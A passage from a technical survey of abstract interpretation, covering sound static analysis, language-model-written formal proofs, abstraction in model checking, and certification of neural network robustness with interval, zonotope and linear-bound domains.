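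That request is reasonable, and Cousot had made a similar complaint a year earlier. Some commercial products, he pointed out, analyse only two iterations of each loop and do not widen, so their results aren't a sound description of the program, and the vendors don't always make this clear to users. But a list of exceptions helps only if someone can check that they don't matter. "No errors, provided the program never calls `eval`" is a useful theorem about a program without `eval`, but it proves very little about one that calls it throughout.

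Astrée's use in practice also weakens the claim that soundness is impractical, at least where programmers will accept a restricted language. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that Astrée had met the criteria of its Ockham evaluation, which tests claims of soundness and disqualifies a tool for a single incorrect finding. The test programs are mostly small pieces of code with planted bugs, so passing is good evidence that a tool is sound but little evidence of how often it raises false alarms on large software. *Static Software Analysis, in the Large* (Cousot, 2008) grants that unsound analysis can help to find bugs, but considers it much less useful where lives depend on having no bugs.

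### Proofs written by language models

Blanchet and colleagues rejected proof assistants because someone would have had to supply the invariants and rework the proofs after each change to the program. The invariant their analyser found for the main loop suggests how much work this would have been. It takes up 4.5 megabytes of text and includes 38,300 octagonal constraints and 1,900 ellipses. It contains over 16,000 floating-point constants, at most 550 of which appear in the program.

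By 2026, language models could do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. One of the researchers, Dino Distefano, had earlier helped create Infer, Facebook's bug finder.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each fuzz test already specifies how to call a library and what counts as a failure. The researchers turned these tests into statements about all inputs. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input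 under 64 megabytes. The proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the small kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Widening similarly makes a rough guess at the invariant, which is then reliably checked.

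These proofs can cover things that Astrée can't. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published specification, and found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs concern compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

They still assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and no dynamically linked libraries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) points out that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them dynamically. Leip's team proved a security property of a complete program on the more common x86 architecture. Their theorem assumes one processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the process. It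 also allows the program to crash in the standard library's start-up code.

Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes getting the specifications and models right. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule out a *logic bug*, such as a login check that accepts the wrong user. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Astrée can miss them for the same reason.

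### Letting a model sort the alarms

Language models can also help sort alarms. VentureBeat reports that when Claude searched open-source software for memory errors, it removed duplicate findings and ranked the rest before people looked at them. Anthropic's team had chosen memory errors because they are easy to confirm. Over 500 findings passed validation.

Alarms from a sound analyser need more care than a model's own bug reports. A model can safely rank them as long as someone eventually deals with them all. If it dismisses one because it looks false, the program no longer has a proof, and an error at that point would go unnoticed. A safer use of the model is to suggest changes to the analysis, such as a new threshold, a pack of variables or a function to partition. A bad suggestion of this kind wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the analyser still checks its own invariant.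 A wrong input range can produce one, however, because the analyser assumes the range is correct without checking it.

An automatic analyser is still a better choice than a machine-written proof for a large family of similar programs that change often. It needs no specification to check for run-time errors, and engineers can rerun it in minutes or hours after each change. It always finishes with a complete list of the operations it could not prove safe, whereas Claude failed to prove some of its targets and needed changes to the code for others. Such changes may not be possible for aircraft software, where even a small edit can require costly recertification. For code that allocates memory freely or has to meet a detailed specification, a machine-written proof is now often more promising.

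An analyser can work together with a language model that writes proofs. Miné notes that a program is free of run-time errors if every remaining alarm can be shown false by other means. With 11 alarms left in 132,000 lines, the language model would have to write proofs for only 11 operations, and it could start from the invariants the analyser has already found.

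## Checking infinite-state systems against temporal properties

Astrée checks that nothing forbidden happens while a control program runs. Engineers may also need to know that something required eventually happens, such as a controller granting every request. *Model checking*, which dates from the early 1980s, covers both kinds of property. A model checker takes a description of a system and a formula about how its states follow one another, and automatically decides whether the system satisfies the formula. The original algorithms handle only finite systems. Abstraction extends them to systems that are infinite or too large to search.

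### Transition systems and temporal formulas

A *transition system* consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and the steps that lead from one state to another. A simple traffic light has three states, with steps from red to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red. A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each has a step to the next. If a program halts, its final state gets a step back to itself, so every run corresponds to an infinite path.

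*Temporal formulas* combine a choice of paths with a choice of moments. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". G means "at every moment", F "now or at some later moment", and X "in the next state". For example:

- AG ¬crash: the system never crashes.
- AF done: every run eventually finishes.
- AG AF red: the light is always eventually red, so whatever has happened so far, it will be red again.
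- EF goal: some run reaches the goal.

The first is a safety property. The second is a *liveness property*, which no finite part of a run can violate because the required event could still come later.

For a finite system, exhaustive search decides all of these. To check AG ¬crash, the model checker starts with the initial states and keeps adding their successors until it finds nothing new. With N states, at most N rounds can add anything. To check AF red, it works backwards, first marking the red state and then repeatedly marking any state whose successors are all marked. Here this adds yellow and then green. A state left unmarked at the end would have an unmarked successor, which would have another, and so on, so some path would avoid red for ever.

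Checking is difficult because the number of states doubles with every bit of memory. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, recall that in 1983 the first version of their algorithm verified a communication protocol with 20 states. Binary decision diagrams, which store large sets of states as compact graphs, later raised the limit to 10²⁰ states and then to over 10¹⁰⁰.

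### Why infinite systems are different

If a program has a counter with no upper limit, the search for reachable states may never end. No algorithm can decide for every program with such counters whether it reaches a given state, because three counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. A Turing machine's memory is a tape of symbols with a reading head. If the symbols are 0 and 1, two counters can store the parts of the tape to the left and right of the head as binary numbers. Moving the head doubles one number and halves the other, which the program can do by counting up and down with the third counter as scratch space. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that even two counters are enough.

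*Hybrid systems* combine discrete modes with continuously changing quantities. A thermostat, for example, switches a heater on and off while the temperature drifts. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved that reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every continuous variable is a clock and all clocks run at the same speed. Reachability becomes undecidable when variables can grow at different rates, because a value of 1/2ⁿ can represent a counter that stands at n, and a variable that grows twice as fast as another can double or halve that value.

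### Merging states

Clarke, Grumberg and Long's *existential abstraction* makes a system smaller by merging states into groups. A group is initial if any of its members is. One group has a step to another if any member of the first has a step to any member of the second.

Let h(s) be the group that contains the state s. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a path of the real system, then h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a path of the abstract one, because merging states never removes a step. So if the real system can reach a bad state b, the abstract system can reach h(b). Therefore, if the abstract system can't reach any group that contains a bad state, the real system can't reach a bad state.

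This is abstract interpretation with α(X) = {h(s) : s in X} and γ(Y) = {s : h(s) in Y}. *An Introduction to Abstract Interpretation (with a Look at Abstract Fixpoint Checking)* (Cousot, 2000) gives these two maps as an example of a Galois connection. The steps between groups are then the best abstract transformer for the steps between states.

A path through the groups may not match any real path, because it can enter a group at one state and leave from another. Merging green and yellow into one group, "go", turns the step from green to yellow into a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. This path violates AG AF red, although the real light always returns to red. Such a path is called a *spurious counterexample*, the model-checking equivalent of a false alarm.

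Because of the same mismatch, an abstract path to a goal doesn't prove that some real run reaches it. Suppose a robot can go from a hall into room 1, and room 2 has an exit, but no door connects the two rooms. Merging the rooms creates an abstract route from the hall to the exit, although the robot can't reach the exit.

Clarke and colleagues proved that a formula that holds in the abstract system also holds in the real one if its only path quantifier is "on every path" and it negates only statements about single states. Each of those statements must also have the same truth value for every state in a group. The result holds because every real path has an image among the abstract paths, so a claim about all abstract paths also covers the real ones. The last example in the table comes from the lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*.

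| Formula | Meaning | If true of the abstract system, true of the real one? |
|---|---|---|
| AG ¬bad | No run reaches a bad state | Yes |
| AF done | Every run finishes | Yes |
| AG (request → AF grant) | Every request eventually succeeds | Yes |
| EF goal | Some run reaches the goal | Not always |
| EG go | Some run stays on "go" for ever | Not always |
| AG EF reset | A reset always remains possible | Not always |

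For formulas with only "some path", falsity rather than truth carries over from the abstract system to the real one. If the abstract system has no route to the goal, the real system has none either. Proving that a system can't get stuck needs care, because the steps added by abstraction can hide a dead end. Clarke and colleagues advise proving the stronger property that the system makes progress, which one of them says in a footnote is what people really want.

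Formulas that mix both quantifiers, such as AG EF reset, need more information. In *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, Dams, Gerth and Grumberg looked for abstractions that preserve such formulas. One solution is to keep a second set of steps, which includes a step from one group to another only if every member of the first has a step to some member of the second. A real run can follow any path made of these steps, so if such a path reaches the goal, some real run does too. An abstraction can also be exact, with all members of a group behaving alike, but Clarke and colleagues found that this requirement usually allows very little simplification.

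Their best-known example is a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. Binary decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, so checking the circuit directly was impractical. They replaced one input and the output with their remainders after division by m, for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. The product of these five numbers is 110,880, which exceeds 2¹⁶, so the five remainders determine a 16-bit output uniquely. The checks took just under 30 minutes on a 1990s workstation.

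A circuit that always reported an overflow would also have passed the first check, so they ran a second one that kept only the number of bits in each value. If the two inputs have at most 16 bits between them, the product fits, and if they have 18 or more, it overflows. With a total of 17, it may or may not overflow. They also used abstractions like these to verify a processor component with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

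### Refining an abstraction after a spurious error

Clarke, Grumberg and Long's users chose the groups themselves. *Predicate abstraction* forms them from a list of yes-or-no statements about the state, called predicates. It merges two states if every predicate has the same value in both, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ groups. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* then extends the list automatically:

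1. Check the property on the abstract system. If it holds, the real system satisfies it too.
2. Otherwise take the abstract counterexample and test whether a real run follows it. If one does, report the error.
3. If none does, add predicates that rule out this counterexample, and start again.

Suppose x is an integer that starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, and the property is that x never equals 7. The obvious first predicate, "x = 7", splits the states into two groups. The group x ≠ 7 contains the initial state, but it also contains 5, and 5 + 2 = 7, so the abstract system has a step from this group to the error. This counterexample is spurious, because the real system's only step from 0 is to 2.

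A natural repair works backwards from the error. The only value that leads to 7 is 5, so the tool adds the predicate "x = 5". The group containing neither 5 nor 7 still contains 3, which leads to 5 and then to 7, so a longer spurious path appears. Adding "x = 3" leaves 1 in the group, adding "x = 1" leaves −1, and so on without end, because each round removes one counterexample but leaves a longer one.

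The predicate "x is even" is enough to rule out the error. Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd, so the abstract system has no path to the error.

A less suitable predicate can also end the refinement, but it takes more work. With "x ≥ 0" on the list, the tool can stop once it has added "x = 5", "x = 3" and "x = 1", because x can reach 1 only from −1, which "x ≥ 0" rules out. If the forbidden value were 1,000,001 instead of 7, the same method would need 500,001 predicates of the form "x = c", while "x is even" would still be enough.

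Many tools find new predicates by *Craig interpolation*. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains how it works. The tool writes the spurious path as a formula that has no solution and cuts it in two. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only symbols that both parts share. For the first spurious path above, the parts are

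x₀ = 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 2

x₁ = 7

and the statement can mention only x₁. "x₁ = 2", "x₁ ≤ 6" and "x₁ is even" all qualify, but only the last one proves the property. With "x ≤ 6", for instance, the initial group still contains 5.

Rümmer notes that the new predicates exclude every abstract error path of the same length, but not paths of other lengths. Cousot classifies interpolation as a "dual narrowing" that doesn't enforce convergence, so unlike widening, it doesn't guarantee that the analysis of an infinite system will stop. In practice the analysis often does stop. Rümmer reports that a related algorithm tends to perform well on infinite systems, even though they typically violate the conditions of its completeness theorem.

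Refinement must end on finite systems, because a group of finitely many states can be split only finitely many times. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced the method in a 2000 conference paper, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They proved that on finite systems it always gives an answer for formulas whose counterexamples are single paths or loops. They also proved that finding the coarsest sufficient refinement is NP-hard, so their tool uses a faster method that may split groups more than necessary. They tried it on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify, and it found a subtle error after three refinements.

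### Is finding the abstraction as hard as finding the proof?

In a 2000 talk, Cousot objected to the idea that refinement makes verification easy. A finite abstraction is always enough to prove one true safety property of one program, as the three-element domain of ⊥, A and ⊤ illustrated, but finding that abstraction is as hard as finding an invariant.

An inductive invariant that excludes the bad states gives such an abstraction directly, with two groups, as with even and odd numbers. Conversely, suppose some finite abstraction proves the property, and take all the states in its reachable groups. This set contains the initial states, no step leads out of it, and it contains no bad state. Membership in the set is therefore an inductive invariant. Rümmer writes the search for one as a set of implications with an unknown statement Inv, which for the counter are:

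x = 0 → Inv(x)

Inv(x) → Inv(x + 2)

Inv(7) → false

A successful abstraction is a solution of these implications, whatever method produced it.

Cousot and Cousot (2000), in *Abstract Testing versus (Abstract) Model-Checking*, argue that designing a new analyser for each program is hardly conceivable, except perhaps for very popular software such as Microsoft Word. They also point out that merging states into groups covers only some abstractions, because each state must belong to exactly one group, whereas intervals such as [0, 2] and [1, 3] overlap. This kind of abstract model checking therefore excludes intervals and polyhedra, along with the widening that lets one analyser handle a whole programming language.

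The best practical reply came from Microsoft, where Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani's SLAM project applied predicate abstraction and refinement to Windows device drivers in the early 2000s. The company made it into a tool for driver developers. SLAM checked rules such as "never acquire a lock that you already hold". In a typical example, a loop acquires a lock and copies a counter n into a variable old. If a request is waiting, the loop releases the lock and adds 1 to n. It repeats as long as n ≠ old, and the program releases the lock after the loop ends.

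If an analysis tracks only the lock, it reports that the driver may acquire it twice without releasing it in between. Tracking the predicate "n = old" as well removes this false alarm. When the driver still holds the lock, n equals old and the loop ends. When the driver has released the lock, n differs from old and the loop can safely acquire it again. The predicate is easy to find because it appears in the loop's test.

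The success with drivers is consistent with the Cousots' theorem. It shows that for rules about the order of operations, the necessary invariant often combines a few conditions the programmer has already written. For numerical properties it often doesn't, as the word "even" in the counter example illustrates.

Using the property can also make analysis over infinite domains more precise. Cousot and Cousot analyse a loop that starts with i = 0, adds 1 to i while i ≠ 100, and then reads the array element A[i], where the valid indices are 1 to 100. Interval analysis with widening gives i ≥ 1 at the read, because the test i ≠ 100 doesn't restore an upper bound. If the analyser instead assumes after each addition that i is between 1 and 100, it computes [0, 99] after the loop test and [1, 100] after the addition.

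The second result confirms the assumption without circular reasoning. If some run violated the bounds, there would be a first violation. The assumption would have held until then, so the analysis would cover the state just before it. But the analysis shows that the next index is between 1 and 100, so there can be no first violation.

### Polyhedra for hybrid systems

In the 1990s, Nicolas Halbwachs and colleagues used polyhedra and widening to analyse systems with continuous variables. If each variable's rate of change stays between constant bounds, the states reachable from a polyhedron as time passes form another polyhedron. The analyser alternates between computing this new polyhedron and applying the discrete changes of mode, and it widens once per cycle.

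A standard example is a gas burner that leaks from time to time. Each leak lasts at most 1 second, and at least 30 seconds pass before the next. Let t be the total time and ℓ the total leaking time, both 0 when the first leak begins. After one cycle, ℓ is at most 1 and t is at least ℓ + 30. The smallest polyhedron that covers both this and the starting point is

0 ≤ ℓ ≤ 1 and t ≥ 31ℓ.

After another cycle ℓ can be as large as 2, but t ≥ 31ℓ still holds, because each cycle adds at most 1 to ℓ and at least 31 times as much to t. Widening therefore drops ℓ ≤ 1 and keeps ℓ ≥ 0 and t ≥ 31ℓ. These two constraints are stable, and the analysis computes the coefficient 31 itself. Since a leak may be in progress, the bound at any moment is ℓ ≤ (t + 30)/31. So once a minute has passed, the burner has leaked for at most a twentieth of the elapsed time.

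If the variables follow more complicated differential equations, the analyser must first bound their rates, which loses precision. A neural network controller adds a further approximation, because the analyser must also bound the network's output at every step.

### Proving that something eventually happens

Merging states often makes liveness properties impossible to prove. For example, the loop "while x > 0 do x := x − 1" ends from every natural number x, but no abstraction that merges its states into finitely many groups can prove this. If there are k groups, a run that starts at x = k + 1 passes through k + 1 states with x > 0, so two of them must be in the same group. The steps between those two states form a cycle that the abstract system can repeat forever.

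The usual solution is a *ranking function*, which gives each state a natural number that falls at every step until "done" holds. In Miné's division function, R serves as the ranking function when B ≥ 1, and here x does. For AG AF red, the number may rise again after each red phase, so assigning 2 to green and 1 to yellow is enough.

An abstract system can record whether each step lowers the rank. The model checker then ignores any path on which the rank falls infinitely often but rises only finitely often. This removes the spurious path on which the traffic light stays on "go", because the step from "go" to itself always lowers the rank from 2 to 1.

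A single number isn't always enough for a rank. Suppose each turn of a loop either lowers y by 1, or lowers x by 1 and sets y to an arbitrary natural number, and the loop ends when neither is possible. The starting values don't limit the number of turns. The pair (x, y) still works as a rank if pairs are compared by x first, and by y only when the x values are equal, because no sequence of such pairs can decrease forever.

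A ranking function only has to work on reachable states, so the proof may need an invariant or a condition on the input. Cousot and Cousot's analyser can find such conditions by alternating forward and backward analysis. Their example computes a factorial by repeatedly multiplying f by n and lowering n until it reaches 0. A forward analysis from the start gives no useful bound on n, which may be negative. A backward analysis from the end shows that n must be at least 0 at the start for the program to finish normally. A second forward analysis using this condition shows that f is always at least 1, which neither direction finds alone. The backward analysis shows only that n ≥ 0 is necessary for the program to finish normally, but using n as the ranking function proves that it is also sufficient, provided the multiplication doesn't overflow.

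### Turning the formula into a program

*Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction to groups that don't overlap. It translates a temporal formula into a small program that takes a set of states and returns exactly those that violate the formula. An ordinary abstract interpreter can then analyse this program in any suitable domain, and if the result is ⊥, the formula holds.

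For AG ¬bad, the program takes any number of steps, keeps the bad states it reaches, and returns the states it started from. For AF done, it moves only through states that are not "done" and records them. If it reaches a recorded state again, it has found a loop that avoids "done" forever. This test relies on the system being finite, so the translation doesn't yet cover liveness in infinite systems.

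One of their examples describes a traffic light and a car that is either stopped or driving. The analysis proves that the car never drives on red, and it takes two rounds instead of the four that the exact computation needs. It raises a false alarm for the claim that whenever the light is green, the car will be driving in the next state. The claim is true, but the abstraction groups the green states with others that don't lead to a state in which the car is driving.

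Baldan and colleagues remove the alarm using *local completeness*. Few domains are complete for every set of states, so this weaker condition requires completeness only for the sets that occur in the analysis at hand. When the condition fails at some step, a repair procedure adds the missing description, which here is the set of the two green states. The procedure also adds the intersection of this set with an existing description, and the analysis then proves the claim.

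The paper's proof rules also keep a set Q of states that definitely violate the formula, chosen so that γ(α(Q)) covers all violating states. If Q is empty, the formula holds. Otherwise, every state in Q is a real counterexample. Counterexample-guided refinement is a special case of such a repair that only splits groups. The paper is theoretical and its examples are small, so it is unclear how well the method scales.

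*Elusive but Coverable* (2026) uses computability theory to study how hard it is to distinguish programs on which an abstraction is locally complete from those on which it isn't. One of its constructions closely matches a proof rule that Baldan and colleagues use, which allows a proof to replace a set of states with a smaller one that has the same abstraction. The paper proposes using its results to divide a program into parts so that analysing them one after another loses as little precision as possible.

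## Bounding the outputs of a neural network

A feedforward network has no loops, so an analyser can go through it in a single pass without widening. Any loss of precision comes from analysing the layers.

### From an input region to an answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the input region and the permitted outputs.
2. Describe the input region in an abstract domain.
3. Apply the abstract transformer of each layer in turn.
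4. Check whether the final description allows only permitted outputs.

A successful check proves the property for the whole region, while a failed one may be a false alarm.

For local robustness, the region usually contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. This is a box, which all the domains in this section can represent exactly. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of another region, the set of images an attacker can make by brightening any of the 84 brightest pixels in an image of the digit 8. With 64-bit numbers, this region contains more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images, which is too many to test, but a single zonotope can represent it exactly.

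In the final check, the analyser should bound the difference between the class scores, because comparing their separate ranges can fail to prove a true property. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes a small network with one input x and two classes. For x between −1 and 1, the scores are a + 1 and a + 2, where a depends on x and lies between 0 and 3. The second score is always higher by exactly 1, but the ranges of the two scores, [1, 4] and [2, 5], overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove that the second class always wins. Because the last layer is affine, the analyser can subtract one row of weights from the other before it inserts any bounds, and then even interval arithmetic gives a difference of exactly 1. If the region also includes x = 2, where the scores are 8 and 6, the second class does not always win, so no sound analysis can prove that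 it does.

Many networks for images have *convolutional layers*, which slide one small table of weights across the picture. These layers are also affine. A 2 × 2 table sliding over a 4 × 4 picture gives nine outputs, so it corresponds to a matrix with 9 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same four weights in different places and zeros elsewhere.

The remaining operation is ReLU. Suppose the analyser has bounded its input v to the interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns v unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always returns 0. Every domain here handles both cases exactly. The difficult case is when the interval crosses zero (l < 0 < u).

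The following network has two such neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂

p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b)

y = p + q.

The true range of y is [0, 2]. If x₁ is at least |x₂|, then neither a nor b is negative, so y = 2x₁. Otherwise at most one of them is positive, and y is either 0 or x₁ + |x₂|. So y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5 are both true, but a given analysis may not be able to prove them.

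### Intervals

For an interval that crosses zero, the transformer is

ReLU([l, u]) = [0, u].

For an affine layer, it is convenient to store each interval as a centre and a radius. If the vectors c and r hold the centres and radii of the inputs, the outputs of Wx + d have centres Wc + d and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. These intervals are the exact range of each output of the layer over the input intervals. Each layer needs two matrix-vector multiplications, so the whole analysis takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

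In the example, a and b both lie in [−2, 2], so p and q lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. These bounds prove neither property. The final addition loses the precision, since the bounds after the ReLUs are exact: 0 and 2 are the extreme values of both p and q. For p to be 2, x₂ must be 1, and for q to be 2, x₂ must be −1, so p and q can't both be 2, but the intervals no longer contain this information.

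Such losses can build up quickly in a deep network. Suppose a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into

((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2).

Applying this layer twice gives back the original pair, but each application makes the intervals √2 times wider, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. ReLUs between the layers don't change this if the added constants keep all the values positive. Zonotopes lose no precision here because they handle affine layers exactly.

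### The zonotope transformer of DeepZ

A zonotope can't describe the bent graph of ReLU exactly, so it needs a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains the graph. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, which encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ.

To find the best slope between 0 and 1, consider the difference ReLU(v) − λv. It is −λv for negative v and (1 − λ)v for positive v. Its smallest value is 0, at v = 0, and its largest is either −λl, at the left end, or (1 − λ)u, at the right end. The vertical distance between the lines has to be the larger of these two numbers. Raising λ increases the first and reduces the second, so the distance is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

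λ = u / (u − l).

The distance is then −ul / (u − l). With half of this distance written as μ, the transformer is

ReLU(v) → λv + μ + με, where μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

and ε is a new noise symbol between −1 and 1. Among all relaxations that change only this neuron's expression, this one has the smallest area in the plane of v and ReLU(v).

In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so λ = ½ and μ = ½. Then

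p = ½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃

q = ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄

y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

The terms with ε₂ cancel because the zonotope records that x₂ raises a and lowers b. The resulting range, [−1, 3], proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5. Its lower bound is worse than the 0 from intervals. A sum of two ReLUs can't be negative, but the lower of DeepZ's parallel lines goes below zero when v is negative. An analyser that runs both domains can intersect the two ranges and get [0, 3].

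DeepZ handles smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), in a similar way. The slope of such a function f is greatest in the middle, so over an interval [l, u] it is never less than the smaller of the slopes at l and u. If λ is this smaller slope, f(v) − λv never decreases, so it stays between its values at l and u. These two values determine the parallel lines. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], this gives about 0.105v + 0.5 + 0.171ε.

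DeepZ's running time depends on the number of noise symbols, m. An affine layer with n inputs and n outputs takes about n²m multiplications, and the ReLU transformer takes time proportional to m for each neuron. The analysis starts with one symbol for each input that can vary, and every ReLU whose input crosses zero adds another. A larger input region makes more ReLU inputs cross zero, so DeepZ takes longer on the same network.

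### Linear bounds and substitution

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues published in 2019, doesn't require the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues had presented in 2018, uses the same kind of bounds. For a ReLU whose input crosses zero, they are

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the same as DeepZ's. It lies above the graph because ReLU is convex. The lower line is sound for every α from 0 to 1, since αv is at most 0 when v is negative and at most v when v is positive.

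The area between the two lines is

½(u − l)(−αl + (1 − α)u).

The area between the upper and lower bounds is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. To minimize it, DeepPoly chooses α = 0 if −l is larger than u and α = 1 if u is larger. For the interval [−2, 2] in the example, both choices give the same area.

With α = 0, the bounds for the example are

0 ≤ p ≤ ½a + 1 and 0 ≤ q ≤ ½b + 1.

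Adding them gives 0 ≤ y ≤ ½(a + b) + 2. The analyser then replaces a and b with their definitions. Since a + b = 2x₁, the bound becomes y ≤ x₁ + 2, and because x₁ is at most 1, y lies in [0, 3]. Inserting the intervals for a and b instead would give an upper bound of 4, no better than interval arithmetic. Replacing each neuron with its bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only inputs remain, is called *back-substitution*. It lets the analyser cancel terms that interval arithmetic would treat as unrelated.

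The choice of α affects the result. With α = 1 for both neurons, the lower bound is y ≥ a + b = 2x₁, which allows y to be −2. The sign of a variable's coefficient determines which bound to substitute. To get an upper bound on p − q, the analyser must use the upper bound for p but the lower bound for q, because subtracting a smaller number gives a larger result.

Back-substitution takes a lot of computation because DeepPoly must repeat it from every layer to find the l and u in each ReLU's formula. Substituting the bounds of n neurons through one layer of n neurons takes about n³ multiplications, and a network with L layers requires about L²/2 such steps. The total grows as n³L², compared with n²L for intervals, so DeepPoly needs thousands of times as much arithmetic for ten layers of 1,000 neurons each. DeepZ can also need n³L² if most neurons cross zero, since m may then approach nL.

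Using interval arithmetic for some of the bounds can save much of this work. CROWN-IBP takes l and u for the hidden neurons from intervals and uses back-substitution only for the outputs. This is much faster but usually looser. GPUPoly, an implementation of DeepPoly for graphics processors, uses intervals more selectively. If the interval for a neuron already excludes a change of sign, the relaxation of its ReLU is exact, so GPUPoly skips the substitution for that neuron. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that this is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. For networks trained on attacked images, however, it took as long as DeepPoly.

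The table compares the three treatments. The last column shows how the amount of arithmetic grows for L layers of n neurons, with at most m noise symbols.

| Method | ReLU when l < 0 < u | Range for y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, u] | [0, 4] | Not proved | Not proved | n²L |
| DeepZ | λv + μ + με | [−1, 3] | Proved | Not proved | n²Lm |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | Between 0 and λ(v − l) | [0, 3] | Proved | Not proved | n³L² |

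The bound of 3 comes from the upper line. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, p and q are both 1, but the line allows each to be 1.5. Proving y ≤ 2.5 requires either using tighter constraints or splitting the input region into cases.

Neither DeepZ nor DeepPoly is more precise in every case. When u is larger than −l, DeepPoly uses v as the lower line, while DeepZ uses λv. DeepPoly's line is higher for positive v and DeepZ's is higher for negative v, so which method gives the better final bound depends on the rest of the network.

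### From small networks to AI²

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified small networks with smooth activation functions by replacing each function with a series of intervals and passing the resulting constraints to a solver. When the solver returned a spurious counterexample, they narrowed the intervals and tried again, as in counterexample-guided refinement. Later tools encoded ReLU networks as exact logical formulas, but often took hours even on simple networks. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found that most formal methods for machine learning verify trained networks, using such solvers, optimisation or abstract interpretation.

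Gehr and colleagues built AI², an analyser that brought abstract interpretation to much larger networks. They tested it on 20 networks, the largest with about 53,000 neurons. It was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional networks, and in a single pass it proved that one of them correctly classifies every brightened version of the image of an 8.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI² to test defences. In one case, an attack called the fast gradient sign method altered an image of a 0, and an undefended network mistook the result for a 9. The attack adds a fixed noise pattern to the image, multiplied by a strength ε, here 0.3. For a network trained with a defence, they proved that this attack fails on the same image at every strength from 0 to 0.3. The proof covers infinitely many images, but they all lie on one line because only the strength varies. It doesn't cover other noise patterns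 of the same size, so it doesn't show that the network is locally robust at 0.3.

AI² treats ReLU as a program with two branches. For each neuron whose value v can be either negative or positive, it splits the zonotope at v = 0, sets v to 0 in the negative part, and merges the two parts into one zonotope. Merging is slow and loses precision, so AI² can also keep the parts separate in a powerset domain, up to a limit that the user sets.

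An example from Anderson and colleagues shows what merging can lose. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and always prefers class B to class A. To prove this, an analyser must show that 2p + 0.1q is always below 4.2, where

p = ReLU(1 + x₁ − 3x₂) and q = 1 + 3x₂.

The true maximum is 4.1. Anderson and colleagues report that AI²'s method fails with a single zonotope, because the merged shape contains the impossible combination p = q = 2. The method succeeds with a limit of two zonotopes.

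DeepZ's transformer needs only one zonotope for the same proof. The input of the ReLU lies in [−2, 2], so the upper line gives p ≤ ½(1 + x₁ − 3x₂) + 1. Substituting this gives

2p + 0.1q ≤ 3.1 + x₁ − 2.7x₂ ≤ 4.1.

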